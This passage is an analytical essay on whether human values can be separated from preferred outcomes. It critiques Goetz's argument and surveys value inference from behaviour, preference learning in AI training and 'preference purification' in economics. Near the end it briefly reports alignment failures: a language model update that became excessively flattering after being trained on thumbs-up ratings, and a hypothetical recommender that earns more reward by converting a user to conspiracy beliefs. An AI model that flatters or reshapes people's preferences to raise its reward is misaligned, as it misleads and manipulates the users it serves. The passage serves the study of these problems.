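- **The Nazis.** Nazi ideology did glorify struggle. But Christopher Browning's *Ordinary Men* (1992) describes a German police battalion whose commander let men opt out before a massacre in Poland. Only about a dozen of some 500 did so at first. Many of those who took part were sickened by it, and Browning explains their obedience more by conformity than by enjoyment.

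The last example matters most for Goetz's argument, because people can commit terrible violence without any taste for it. A history of violence is therefore weak evidence of a widespread preference for violence. Goetz also says that better weapons and gentler values have kept the total amount of violence roughly constant for a thousand years. But Manuel Eisner's historical estimates suggest that yearly homicides in Western Europe fell from more than 20 per 100,000 people in the late Middle Ages to about 1 in the twentieth century. Deaths in war changed much less regularly.

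Even if Goetz were right about all his examples, they would support only a limited conclusion. People have also agreed only fairly recently that slavery is wrong, and that is no reason to doubt it. But Goetz fairly points out that a trend towards tolerance doesn't prove tolerance correct just because knowledge has grown over the same period. Neither the age of a moral view nor its popularity settles whether it is right. A Viking who enjoyed raiding and was proud of it had a preference that his neighbours approved of, but the people in the monastery he burned had good reason to object.

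## The argument that no rule separates preferences from preferred outcomes

Goetz's readers seem to side with organismal preferences when they excuse contraception and admire kindness to strangers, but not when they condemn violence and prejudice. He uses this inconsistency in a general argument with five steps:

1. If we always count organismal preferences as true values, we have to approve of dispositions we reject, such as an enjoyment of violence.
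2. If we always count evolutionary preferences as true values, we have to condemn dispositions we accept, such as a desire for sex without children.
3. If we decide case by case, our verdicts come from the values we already hold, so we can't use them to discover which values are our true ones.
4. There is therefore no principled way to separate a creature's preferences from its preferred outcomes.
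5. A value therefore consists of knowledge, algorithms and environment taken together, and changing any of them changes the value.

An algorithm here means any procedure the brain follows, whether or not the person is aware of it. Goetz argues at length against always siding with the organism, but he leaves the case against always siding with evolution mostly implicit, presumably because few of his readers were tempted by that position.

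### One rule in two towns

Goetz argues against a picture of the mind that he traces to Plato, who modeled philosophy on geometry. A geometric proof is valid wherever anyone works through it. By analogy, philosophers suppose that a person's values are statements stored in her mind, and that her reasoning is only a tool for acting on them. If so, someone could copy the statements into a better reasoner, move that reasoner to a new environment, and be sure it still had her values. Goetz thinks this would fail because no brain separates its statements from its procedures.

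Suppose that Leo always eats at the restaurant with the longest queue. In his home town, people queue for the best cooking, so he eats well. On holiday in a port, the longest queue is outside the place nearest the cruise ships, and he eats badly. If $\pi$ is Leo's rule and $E$ gives the result of following a rule in a particular town, then

$$E_{\text{home}}(\pi)=\text{good food} \qquad E_{\text{port}}(\pi)=\text{bad food}$$

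These results are Leo's preferred outcomes, in the sense that his disposition brings them about. But it would be odd to conclude that he wants good food at home and bad food on holiday. We would normally look for a preference that stays the same from town to town. He might want good food, in which case his rule fails in the port, or a lively crowd, in which case it works in both places. His dinners at home fit both preferences equally well. Goetz claims that no principled rule determines which one we should attribute to Leo.

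### Fred and the lecturer

Goetz doubts that asking Leo what he wants would settle the matter. He imagines a researcher who interviews Fred about his preferences and writes a utility function for him, a formula that scores outcomes by how much Fred wants them. Fred's choices then deviate from the ones that would score best, always in the same direction. Goetz asks whether Fred is biased, or whether "the Fred-system" has a preference that is missing from Fred's beliefs.

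Perhaps Fred says he wants the quickest drive to work, but every morning he takes the river road, which is five minutes slower. The researcher could tell him how long each route takes. If Fred switches, he had probably misjudged the time. If he stays on the river road and says the view is worth five minutes, the researcher left the view out of the formula. The case is harder if Fred accepts the figures, insists he cares only about speed, and still takes the river road.

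Goetz also tells an "allegedly true story" about a psychology lecturer who paced while teaching a class about conditioned behaviour. His students leaned forward when he moved to the left of the room and acted bored when he moved to the right. By the end of the semester, he was giving the entire lecture from the front left corner, and he hadn't noticed until the students asked him why. Goetz asks whether the lecturer had a bias towards the left, a preference for attentive students, or a preference that became a bias when he kept standing there the next semester. Goetz thinks there is no right answer.

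The students' success is already some evidence that the lecturer cares about their attention, since leaning forward could hardly have moved a man who was indifferent to it. A new class could provide more evidence by looking interested only when he stands on the right. If he soon moves over, he is still responding to attention. If he stays on the left for weeks while the students yawn, standing there has become a habit.

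Psychologists have used a similar test on rats. Christopher Adams, in *Variations in the Sensitivity of Instrumental Responding to Reinforcer Devaluation* (1982), trained rats to press a lever for food pellets, then made some of the rats ill after they ate the pellets, so that those rats no longer wanted them. He then gave all the rats the lever without any pellets, so they could not learn anything new by pressing it. Rats that had earned only 100 pellets in training pressed less if the pellets had made them ill, while rats that had earned 500 pressed about as much either way. The less experienced rats seem to have been pressing to get pellets, and the others out of habit. Later researchers have had difficulty producing this shift to habit in people by training them for longer. But the method gives a principled way to distinguish a preference for an outcome from a procedure that used to produce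 it, a distinction Goetz says no brain contains.

These tests will not sort every case. In the last week of the semester, the lecturer may have stood in the corner partly for the attention and partly from habit, in no exact proportion. The two are still different, and in clearer cases we can tell them apart. Goetz could fairly reply that people mostly argue about the unclear cases, but that would show only that some cases have no clear answer, not that preferences are never distinct from outcomes.

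### Other rules and other questions

The failure of Goetz's two rules does not show that every rule fails. A jury would reach wrong verdicts if it always believed witnesses or if it never did, but it can still have good reason to believe one witness over another, because it can consider whether she had a clear view or a motive to lie. To separate preferences from preferred outcomes, we might ask whether a person has a false belief, whether new information would change what she does, or whether she approves of her disposition after careful thought. These tests may also have problems, but Goetz would have to identify them before concluding that no rule works.

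His counterexamples also shift the question from which preferences are true to which deserve to be preserved. He rejects the rule that organismal preferences are true ones because it would require us to approve of violence or destroy the friendly snakes. But the rule requires this only if every true preference deserves to be preserved, and a man who goes out looking for fights has a real preference that he ought not to act on.

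Wuwei extended his reply about sugary food to violence and snakes, but he treated racism differently. He suggested that a higher principle, such as treating like cases alike, cancels the racist preference instead of outweighing it. This fits how fair-minded people usually think. A judge who notices that she dislikes a defendant's accent tries to give that dislike no weight at all in the sentence.

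In a comment soon after the post, Goetz said he was not comfortable using "preference" and "value" interchangeably. He connected preferences with liking things, such as chocolate and fast cars, and values with more structured ideas, such as justice and liberty. This distinction makes his original argument harder to sustain, since showing that a man likes violence would no longer show that he values it.

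The charge of circularity is stronger. In Goetz's view, a person's network of preferences could settle into any of many stable states, such as a Catholic one, a Nazi one or a modern tolerant one. People in each state find their own judgments obvious and think they have a principle for telling values from biases, but they are only applying the values they already have. This does happen, as when someone calls a liking for violence an outdated heuristic only because he disapproves of it.

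But a pacifist and a boxer could agree about whether a man likes fighting. The circularity arises when people ask whether he should keep that preference, because they have to start from values they already hold. Even then they can change their minds, as when they notice that two of their values conflict.

Wuwei also complained that disagreement across history doesn't disprove a view about values, just as widespread belief in a flat earth doesn't disprove a round one. He thought a better view would start from how people's inconsistent intuitions tend to become more coherent, rather than from what everyone already agrees on. Goetz answered that he had not been attacking the idea of universal values. He had brought in history to answer the objection that people must be following some rule, since they agree about most cases. This is a reasonable use of history, because people can agree for shared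 cultural reasons. However, it only removes one argument for a rule and doesn't show that there isn't one.

### Quine's rabbit

Goetz supports his conclusion with an analogy from the philosopher W. V. Quine, who imagined a linguist studying an unknown language. A speaker says "gavagai" whenever a rabbit runs past. The word might mean "rabbit", but it might also mean "attached part of a rabbit" or "brief stage in the life of a rabbit". Pointing doesn't help, because anyone who points at a rabbit also points at its parts. The linguist could ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one, but first he has to work out which of the speaker's expressions means "is the same as". If he translates that expression as "belongs with" instead, the speaker's answers are consistent with "gavagai" meaning "attached part of a rabbit".

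In *Ontological Relativity* (1968), which Goetz cites, Quine concluded that there is no fact about which of these translations is correct, because there are no facts about meaning beyond what behaviour determines. Goetz thinks the same is true of values, which we cannot divide more finely than the behaviour of an agent in its environment. He still thinks a claim about what Fred values can be true or false, as long as it is limited to how Fred actually decides in his environment.

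Many philosophers reject Quine's conclusion. Noam Chomsky objected that evidence never completely settles a scientific theory either, and we do not infer that there are no facts about physics. A fact can exist even if we can't find it out. Julius Caesar had some number of hairs on his head when he died, though nobody will ever know how many.

Even if Quine was right, his argument supports less than Goetz needs. Quine held that the choice between translations would remain open even if we knew everything the speaker was disposed to say or do in any circumstances, including ones that never arise. Leo's possible preferences, however, would give him different dispositions. If a reliable friend told him about a better restaurant with no customers, he would be disposed to leave the queue if he wanted good food and to stay if he wanted a crowd. Anna and Beth in the long grass come closer to Quine's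 example, because a difference in their preferences exactly offsets a difference in their beliefs, but even they would make different bets.

Goetz's argument is more convincing where a person has no settled disposition. A Viking who loves raiding gets danger, silver, fame and the company of his friends all at once. In a modern city he could get danger from climbing, money from banking and company from a choir, but he has never had to choose between them. There may be no fact about which he values most, because nothing in his life has given him a reason to form a view. He would have to decide, and his decision might depend on which he happened to try first.

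### Why a thousand dinners may not help

Goetz considers a method for settling many ambiguous cases together when none can be settled alone. It assigns a probability to each interpretation of each piece of behaviour, then refines all the probabilities at once. He thinks it would fail because the cases lack the right kind of mutual information, so resolving one ambiguity would not help to resolve another. We want to know whether a person's true value would agree with what her stated preferences recommend for a different reasoner, or in a different environment, and he believes no case contains that information.

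The mathematics supports part of this. Suppose we begin by thinking that Leo is equally likely to want good food or a crowd. Each dinner $d$ multiplies the odds in favour of good food by

$$\frac{P(d \mid \text{he wants good food})}{P(d \mid \text{he wants a crowd})}$$

At home, both preferences would lead him to the longest queue, so this ratio is 1. After a thousand dinners the odds are still $1^{1000}=1$, and we have learned nothing about what he wants. Goetz is right that a huge amount of evidence from one environment can be useless for predicting behaviour in another.

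Suppose that Leo hears in the port about an excellent, empty restaurant behind the church. If he wants good food, there is a 90 per cent chance that he will go there, and if he wants a crowd, only a 10 per cent chance. If he goes, the odds that he wants good food rise to 9 to 1, so we learn more from this one dinner than from the previous thousand. We couldn't get this information from the dinners at home, but we could get it from other observations. People have also already lived in many different environments, and some changes in environment separate outcomes that used to occur together, as diet cola separates sweetness from sugar.

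Vassar suggested weighing the preferences that people would have in the various environments they might create for themselves. Goetz replied that this was an attempt to get information without making a new observation, like trying to improve an estimate of an asteroid's current position by simulating its path into the future and then back again. That is a good objection to anyone who only imagines what Leo would do in the port. But taking Leo there, or even asking him, is a new observation, more like looking at the asteroid again next week. His answer may be unreliable, since people often mispredict their own choices, but it is still some evidence.

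Goetz also argues that we should not expect a person's true values to be correlated. He compares the search for values to factor analysis, which psychologists use to reduce thousands of answers on personality tests to a few underlying traits, and says such traits are independent by definition. In fact, researchers can choose methods that allow the factors to be correlated. He accepts that the ways people make decisions will be correlated, because a brain can save effort by using one procedure for several purposes. But he thinks these correlations show only how a brain carries out its values, not how the values would apply elsewhere.

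That conclusion seems hasty. If Leo gives up one rule after another when he learns that it no longer gets him what it used to, we have some reason to expect him to give up the next one too. Much of what we need to know about him in a new environment is how he responds when a rule stops working.

### Where a value ends

The last step of Goetz's argument treats the environment as part of the value. He argues that evolution can prepare an animal to behave well either by putting knowledge in its brain or by relying on some regular feature of its surroundings. The biology is sound. For example, most mammals make their own vitamin C, but our ancestors lost the ability, probably because their diet already supplied plenty of it.

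It doesn't follow that the food supply was part of what they valued. A sailor relies on the trade winds to reach the Caribbean, and we could not explain his arrival without them, but they are not part of his wish to get there. If the winds changed, he would still want to get there but would be less likely to succeed. Similarly, Leo's surroundings help explain why he eats well at home, but that does not make them part of his preference.

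Goetz's definition also makes it hard to say that anyone has learned a better way to get what they want. If Leo buys a guidebook and starts eating well on holiday, his knowledge has changed, so according to Goetz he now has a different value. It is more natural to say that he wanted good food all along and has become better at finding it.

One commenter made a related point about the abolition of slavery in Britain, which she thought looked a lot like people learning for the first time that slavery was wrong. She mentioned the effect of a diagram of a slave ship, which abolitionists first published in 1788 and which showed how tightly the captives were packed. On Goetz's account, people who saw the diagram and turned against the trade had acquired a new value. But many of them may already have cared about such suffering without having pictured it. If we call every such change a new value,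 we can't distinguish people who learned from the diagram what the captives suffered from people who had to learn to care about the captives at all.

Taken literally, the definition also implies that Leo's values change whenever a restaurant opens in his town. Goetz could limit the definition to changes in Leo's surroundings that matter, but to identify those he would need some idea of what Leo values apart from his present surroundings, and the argument is supposed to show that nobody can have one.

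Another commenter, Matt Simpson, drew the boundary inside the person. He said he was a set of programs running on the system called "Matt Simpson", rather than the entire system. The system also wanted to attack other males, but he counted that as working against his values. Goetz replied that Simpson's preferences were more like several groups that vote on what to do, and that Simpson wanted to remove the ones that usually lost. He warned that a preference Simpson was ashamed of might be valuable in rare situations. He also thought it would be dishonest to call what remained "human values", because human values are the ones people actually have, however messy.

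His most important reply was that Simpson would still have to decide what his remaining preferences implied in new environments. This seems right, because removing unwelcome dispositions doesn't make the remaining ones any clearer. Suppose Simpson disowns his aggression and keeps only his loyalty to his friends. He may still not know whether loyalty requires him to obey a friend's old instructions after an illness has changed the friend's mind.

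### Human values in a machine

Goetz argues that giving human values to an AI is an ill-posed problem with no complete solution, and that the only consistent way to produce something with human values is to produce more humans. He thinks this holds whether or not there are absolute values, meaning values that are correct whatever anyone thinks. If there are none, we have only human values, which have no unambiguous interpretation outside human life. If there are, a machine should follow them instead of human values whenever we can discern them.

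A commenter, pjeby, said the post's real claim seemed to be that only humans in a human environment can have human values. This summary is better, but also more troubling for Goetz. If a value includes its environment, our great-grandchildren won't have our values either, however closely they resemble us, and the difficulty would apply to raising children as well as to building machines.

Absolute and human values are also not necessarily alternatives, because one absolute truth might be that it is good for creatures to get what they value. A machine that followed absolute values would then still have to find out what people value, and Goetz's problem would return.

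Vassar pointed out a further gap in the argument when he replied that an AI should want people to enjoy sweet tastes instead of liking them itself. Goetz answered that he meant machines that have human values themselves, which he thought would be much safer than a single AI in charge of everything. He also asked why anyone should want people to go on liking fat, sugar and salt for the rest of history, which he called "a tragic waste of a universe". The economist Robin Hanson replied that deciding which features of ourselves should last was a key hard problem, since some seem hopelessly provincial and others more universally good.

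Vassar's distinction shows that a machine could serve human values without sharing human tastes, so the differences between its body and ours matter less than Goetz suggests. But the machine would still need to know what people want. That is harder to know if the machine changes their surroundings, because people may then have to choose between things that used to come together, as the Viking does in the city.

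Goetz's more careful conclusion is that we have some information about how human values extend beyond humans, but that the further an agent and its environment are from the human case, the more value systems are consistent with what we know. He expects people to argue mostly about these extensions. This is plausible, and it doesn't depend on his claim that values include their environment, as Leo's case shows. Two preferences that always favor the same restaurant at home can favor different ones in the port, and a third might differ from both somewhere else.

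*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) describes the term "human values" as notoriously imprecise and says it is unclear how to make it precise enough for a machine. The most common approach is to define values as preferences, but that helps only if we can say what a person's preferences are. *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology* suggests that the science of how human values evolved might help. Goetz thought this science could not tell us which dispositions to count as values.

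An ill-posed problem can sometimes be solved well enough for practical use. The mathematician Jacques Hadamard called a problem well posed if it has a solution, the solution is unique, and small changes in the data change it only slightly. Sharpening a blurred photograph fails this test because many different scenes could have produced the same blurred image. Engineers sharpen photographs anyway by adding assumptions, such as that most objects have clear edges. A comment on *I still endorse my Reducing Goodhart sequence* takes a similarly practical view of values, arguing that a machine could study human values with the cautious, experimental methods of the softer sciences, without having to find the one true utility function.

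We could use such methods to learn which restaurant Leo would choose, and perhaps why. They would help less with the Viking, who may have no settled preference to discover. Engineers sharpening a photograph can check their assumptions against other pictures of the same scene. But someone extending the Viking's values to a life he never imagined may have nothing comparable to check against, so the assumptions are partly a choice about what he should come to value.

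## Inferring values from behaviour

Goetz's imaginary researcher wrote a utility function for Fred and could not tell whether Fred's departures from it were biases or preferences it had left out. Computer scientists and economists have run into the same problem. Computer scientists met it when they tried to write programs that learn what people want by watching them, and their work on it includes a proof. Economists met it when they tried to judge policies by people's preferences after psychologists had shown that trivial details change people's choices.

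### A person as a planner and a reward

Inverse reinforcement learning methods work out someone's goals from their actions. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced early versions in 2000, assuming that the person chose optimally. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what a program could learn without knowing how rational the person was.

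Their model of a person has three parts. The policy, $\pi$, specifies what the person does in every possible situation. The reward function, $R$, scores each action in each situation from −1 to 1, according to how much the person values it. The planner, $p$, is the rule that turns a reward function into a policy, with all the person's skill, ignorance and bias included. A planner and a reward function are compatible with the person's behaviour when

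$$p(R)=\pi$$

Armstrong and Mindermann suppose that the program already knows the whole policy, so it has nothing more to learn by watching.

Suppose a radio has two buttons, one for music and one for news, and Mira always presses the music button. At least three combinations of what she values and how she chooses are compatible with her behaviour.

| Explanation | Reward for music | Reward for news | Planner |
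|---|---|---|---|
| Mira is rational and likes music | 1 | 0 | Choose the highest reward |
| Mira is anti-rational and dislikes music | −1 | 0 | Choose the lowest reward |
| Mira has no values | 0 | 0 | Press "music" whatever the rewards are |

A program meant to help Mira should play music if the first explanation is right and news if the second is. If the third is right, what the program plays makes no difference to her.

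There are more possibilities than these three. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. The proof takes one line, because a planner that always produces Mira's policy, whatever the rewards, is compatible with every reward function. Watching her therefore rules out no reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann also apply an earlier result by Tom Everitt and colleagues about regret, the value lost by not taking the best course of action. Whatever the program does, its regret would be at least half the worst possible regret under at least one reward function that it can't exclude.

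Researchers already knew of milder ambiguities. Doubling all of Mira's rewards would change neither her choices nor her preferences. A person's choices in one environment may also fit several goals, as Leo's dinners at home did, but if the person chooses optimally, watching them in other environments can show which goal they have. The new ambiguity remains however many environments we observe. Leo's dinner at the empty restaurant would be evidence that he wanted good food only if he tends to choose what he wants. If he tended to choose what he wanted least, the same dinner would be evidence that he wanted a crowd.

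### Why simplicity does not help

Nobody would take the anti-rational Mira seriously, and it is tempting to reject her as needlessly complicated. Scientists often choose between explanations that fit the data equally well by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, $K$, which is the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of something. They prove two results for any programming language that can express a few basic operations briefly:

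1. Pairs like the three in the table are among the simplest compatible with the policy. Each is at most a small constant, $c$, more complex than the simplest one.
2. Any compatible pair $(p,R)$ has an opposite, $(-p,-R)$, which is also compatible and whose complexity differs from its own by at most $c$. Here $-p$ is the planner that treats every reward function as $p$ would treat its negative.

The first result holds because every compatible pair already contains the policy, which anyone can obtain by running $p$ on $R$. From the policy, a few more lines of code produce the pair in which Mira has no values. They set every reward to zero and define a planner, $p_\pi$, that always returns $\pi$. For every compatible pair, therefore,

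$$K(p_\pi,0)\le K(p,R)+c$$

Similar steps produce the other two pairs. The second result holds because two minus signs cancel, so $(-p)(-R)=p(R)=\pi$, and adding them takes very little code.

The restriction on languages is needed because someone could design a language in which the correct pair is a single symbol and every other pair is very long, though they would have to know the correct pair first.

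Armstrong and Mindermann also believe that a preference for simplicity would lead a program away from the truth. They conjecture that any pair matching our ordinary judgements about a person's values and mistakes would be considerably more complex than the strange ones, and they support this with examples. In one experiment, the amount people were willing to pay for goods depended on the last digits of their social security numbers. The effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine, and a full description of the planner would have to include such details. Standards of rationality also vary between cultures, so a description of someone's mistakes contains information about whoever is judging them.

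The conjecture might be false, because the shortest description of Mira's behaviour might mention her liking for music and her way of pursuing it. The correct pair would then be about as simple as the strange ones, and about as simple as its own opposite. The two proved results are therefore enough to show that simplicity can't identify what she wants, even if the conjecture is false. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that changing the measure does not help much either. For example, the measure could include how long a description takes to run, but the pair in which Mira has no values runs about as fast as her policy does.

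### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem concerns behaviour alone. Armstrong and Mindermann use a hand of poker to show what else might help us infer values. Alice has a full house, and Bob can beat her only if he holds the two remaining tens, which is unlikely, though he has been betting very confidently. She calls instead of folding. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win, or she may want to charm him by letting him win and have judged from his confidence that he will.

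In this hand, the two aims are exact opposites, yet both lead Alice to call. With one aim, she examines the cards and calls if her chance of winning is above half, while with the other she examines Bob's manner and calls if her chance is below half. Someone who could read her procedure could tell which aim she had. With a real Alice, they would first have to find out which brain activity represents her chance of winning, which is itself hard.

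People also judge each other's aims every day without reading brains, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share "normative assumptions" about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational. They hope that a few of these assumptions, with enough data, would let a program infer the rest. They compare their result to David Hume's argument that we cannot derive what ought to be from what is. The comparison is loose, since what Mira wants is a fact about her, but her choices do not supply a standard for calling any of them a mistake.

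Armstrong and Mindermann object to using evolution to supply the missing assumptions. Some apparent biases could be good uses of limited brainpower in our ancestors' environments, but they think this would be extremely difficult to work out in practice. They also object that this approach treats human goals as roughly the same as evolution's, "which is certainly not the case".

### Programs that look for particular errors

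For years, the usual assumption was that people choose well apart from random slips. In this model, the probability of an action $a$ is

$$P(a)\propto e^{\alpha U(a)}$$

where $U(a)$ is the action's expected value to the person and $\alpha$ measures how reliable they are. At $\alpha=0$ they choose at random, and as $\alpha$ grows they choose the best action more and more often. The model goes wrong when errors all point the same way. As Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, point out, a program might predict the behaviour of a daily smoker very well and still miss that the smoker wants to quit.

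Evans and colleagues wrote a program that infers preferences and errors together. It allows for false beliefs and for a kind of temptation called hyperbolic discounting, in which a person divides the value of anything $d$ steps away by $1+kd$, where $k$ measures their impatience.

Suppose that $k=1$ and a man values a meal at a vegetarian café at 12 and a doughnut at 6. At home, he is five minutes from the café and three from a doughnut shop on the way. The café is worth $12/6=2$ to him and the doughnut $6/4=1.5$, so he sets off for the café. Outside the shop, the doughnut is worth 6 and the café, now two minutes away, only $12/3=4$, so he goes in. If he had foreseen this, he could have taken a street that avoids the shop. Even if that added a minute, the café would have been worth $12/7$, or about 1.7, when he left home, still more than the doughnut's 1.5.

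The program infers a walker's preferences from such walks. In one test, the walker ate at a doughnut shop twice and at the café once. The program gave a probability of 0.59 that he preferred the café, whereas a version that did not allow for temptation inferred that he preferred doughnuts and treated the café visit as a slip. The 0.59 is hardly decisive, but it favours the café, while a count of his meals would favour the doughnut shop. When a walker took a long way round, the program also allowed for the possibility that he had been heading for a noodle shop without knowing it was closed.

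Evans and colleagues then showed 120 people similar walks, after first showing them two that suggested the walker preferred the café. People gave their highest ratings to explanations in which the walker gave in to temptation or avoided it. This is good evidence that the program's assumptions resemble people's, and Armstrong and Mindermann say that assumptions of this kind are needed. Because the walkers were imaginary, the ratings can't show whether the explanations are correct.

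### Learning the errors from data

A program that infers people's values from their behaviour can get those values badly wrong if it allows for the wrong kind of human error. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) imagine a student who starts a paper a month early, expecting it to take two weeks, but misses the deadline because she underestimated how long the work would take. A program designed to account only for temptation might infer that she enjoys writing late into the night, and delete her draft so that she could enjoy writing it again.

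Shah and colleagues therefore tried to learn the planner itself. They still had to assume that a person plans the same way across similar tasks, and either that the program is told what the person wants in some of those tasks or that the person chooses almost optimally. They tested these ideas on simulated people moving through small mazes. Some were rational, and others were short-sighted, impatient, overconfident or underconfident. Half also made random slips. They scored the program by the reward a perfect planner would earn by pursuing the inferred goals, as a share of the maximum.

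| What the program did | Average score |
|---|---|
| Assumed perfect choices | 67.0% |
| Assumed good choices with random slips | 79.7% |
| Learned the planner from tasks with known goals | 89.5% |
| Learned planner and goals together, starting from perfect choices | 86.4% |
| Learned planner and goals together, with no such starting point | 2.6% |

The last row shows Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem in practice. This version predicted behaviour better than the others. When the researchers moved the walls of the maze, it predicted 72 per cent of a rational walker's moves, compared with 64 per cent for the version that started from the assumption of perfect choices. Yet it learned almost nothing about what any walker wanted. Success at predicting people is therefore poor evidence that a program has correctly inferred their values.

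The two successful methods also had a drawback, because the neural network that learned the planner could only approximate good planning. For the rational walkers who made no slips, an exact model of rational choice scored 98 per cent and the planner learned from known goals scored 87. However, the exact model scored below 10 per cent for some walkers who did make slips. Shah and colleagues concluded that programs would need a compromise between learning biases from data and building in what psychologists already know about them. They could measure success only because they had chosen the simulated people's goals themselves, and nobody has a list of real people's goals to check results against.

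Later theoretical work made the choice of assumptions look even more important. In 2024, Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate showed that a slightly wrong model of how someone chooses can lead to very large errors about what they want.

### From watching people to asking them

Developers of AI language models have mostly turned to asking people which of two answers they prefer. IEAI (2026), the institute for AI ethics at the Technical University of Munich, describes several ways in which developers now train models on preferences, some of which come from other language models instead of people. In a common method, the probability that a rater prefers answer $A$ to answer $B$ is

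$$\frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)}+e^{r(B)}}$$

where $r$ is the value of an answer to the rater. This is the older model of good choices with random slips, applied to two options. If raters regularly choose flattering answers when they would be better served by honest ones, the method records flattery as something they value.

Something like this seems to have happened in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update that had made its GPT-4o model excessively flattering. OpenAI said that a new training signal, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, had probably contributed. Users did like those answers, at least when they clicked. Deciding that the ratings were a poor guide to what users wanted from the model required a further judgement.

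A system can also change what people want. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical user, Bob, who does not want to see conspiracy theories but would always want to see them if he became a believer. He scores the first one he sees at −100 and each later one at 100. Over three or more steps, a system that adds up the scores he gives at each step will get the highest total by converting him.

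Carroll and colleagues compare eight standards for such cases, including serving the preferences Bob starts with. They find that each either encourages influence that people may not want or is so cautious that the system should often do nothing. They also point out that the same numbers could describe a change we would welcome, such as Bob coming to love exercise after hating it. We therefore need something outside the mathematics to decide which of his preferences to serve. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* goes further and questions whether preferences adequately represent people's values.

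### The choices people would make without error

Economists have traditionally judged policies by how well they satisfy people's preferences, and have treated people's choices as evidence of those preferences. It is harder to infer preferences from choices when the choices vary for no good reason. In an experiment by Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler, students who could choose either a mug or money valued the mug at a median of \$3.12. Students who were given the mug first and could then sell it back valued it at \$7.12, although both groups could leave with either a mug or money. One or both of these figures might be a mistake, but the experiment does not show which.

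In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) call economists' usual response to inconsistent choices "preference purification". The economist treats the inconsistencies as mistakes, reconstructs what the person would have chosen without them, and judges policies by those reconstructed preferences.

Thaler and Cass Sunstein made this approach popular in *Nudge* (2008). Their standard example is a cafeteria where customers tend to take whatever food is displayed most prominently. The manager has to put something at the front, so Thaler and Sunstein recommend the arrangement that makes customers "better off, as judged by themselves". They count a decision as bad if the person would not have made it with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control.

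Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed a more cautious method. They separate a person's options from the conditions in which she chooses, such as how a shop displays the food. If she always picks the apple over the chocolate bar, whatever the conditions, the apple counts as better for her. If her choice varies, the method does not rank the two, unless the economist can discard some of her choices because something impaired her attention or reasoning.

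Deciding which choices to discard can be difficult. In a study by Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen, workers chose a snack to eat a week later. They were more likely to choose an unhealthy one if asked in the late afternoon, when most would have been hungrier, even if the snack would arrive at the same time of day. An economist could discard the afternoon choices because hunger distorts judgement, and conclude that the workers prefer healthy snacks. But the economist could instead discard the choices made after lunch, because people who have just eaten may underestimate how hungry they will be next week.

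Even a plain inconsistency does not reveal which choice is wrong. Many people would rather have \$500,000 for certain than a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of \$2.5 million, an 89 per cent chance of \$500,000 and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. Many of the same people prefer a 10 per cent chance of \$2.5 million to an 11 per cent chance of \$500,000. If nothing has a utility of zero, expected utility theory implies

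$$\begin{aligned}\text{first choice:}\quad & 0.11\,u(\$500{,}000)>0.10\,u(\$2.5\text{m})\\ \text{second choice:}\quad & 0.11\,u(\$500{,}000)<0.10\,u(\$2.5\text{m})\end{aligned}$$

In the Allais paradox, people often make two choices that are inconsistent under expected utility theory, and changing either one would satisfy the theory equally well. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which people disagreed about the rational answer to the paradox, and some changed their minds when they heard an argument for the other side.

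### A rational agent inside the person

Infante and colleagues object that purification treats a person as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell. They argue that the method works only if everyone has a hidden capacity to form consistent preferences, and that no psychological theory explains how this capacity would work. They don't accuse economists of literally believing in such an agent.

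Infante and colleagues ask readers to imagine Joe, who tends to take cake when it is at the front of the counter, and then to give him Einstein's intelligence, a supercomputer's memory, Gandhi's self-control and all published information. The position of the cake might still affect him, because seeing it could draw his attention to how pleasant it would be, and no fact or rule of logic determines exactly how much that pleasure should count against his health. If so, correcting every error in his reasoning would still not give him one fixed preference. Infante and colleagues accept that some choices are mistakes, as when a household pays more for identical energy because the tariffs are confusing.

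The philosopher Daniel Hausman, who had defended a version of purification, replied in *On the Econ within* (2016). He separates three criticisms: that purified preferences have no basis in psychology, that there is little evidence about them, and that policy should help people choose instead of satisfying such preferences. He also thinks we can sometimes identify what Joe really prefers without imagining an inner agent. If Joe cares about his health and appearance and deeply regrets his sugar binges, that is evidence that he prefers fruit.

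Infante and colleagues answer that Joe's regret may depend on where he is. He regrets the cake when he is in front of the mirror, but if he had arrived at the cafeteria with too little money for cake, he might have regretted having to eat fruit. He also cares about small pleasures and being spontaneous. If we asked him which situation brings out his true self, his answer might also depend on where we asked him.

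This is a good reply about the Joe they describe, but Hausman had a slightly different Joe in mind. Some people regret every binge, in the cafeteria as well as at the mirror, and ask their friends to hide the biscuits. Their regret does not vary with context, so we can reasonably use it as evidence. We can investigate whether a particular person is like this, and many people may not be.

Beck (2023), in *The Econ within or the Econ above*, tries to defend purification by distinguishing two kinds of rationality. Procedural rationality concerns how well someone reasons, while structural rationality concerns whether their attitudes fit together. Beck argues that an account based on structural rationality does not need an inner agent. An economist could, for example, look for preferences that would make Joe's attitudes consistent, without supposing that some part of Joe has already formed them.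 This avoids the inner agent, but Joe could become consistent either by giving up cake or by ceasing to worry about eating it, and the economist could not use consistency alone to decide which to recommend. In the continuing wider dispute about what preferences are, Johanna Thoma notes in her *Reply to Hausman* (2023) that Hausman concedes that the constraints of decision theory are idealisations.

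### How these arguments differ from Goetz's

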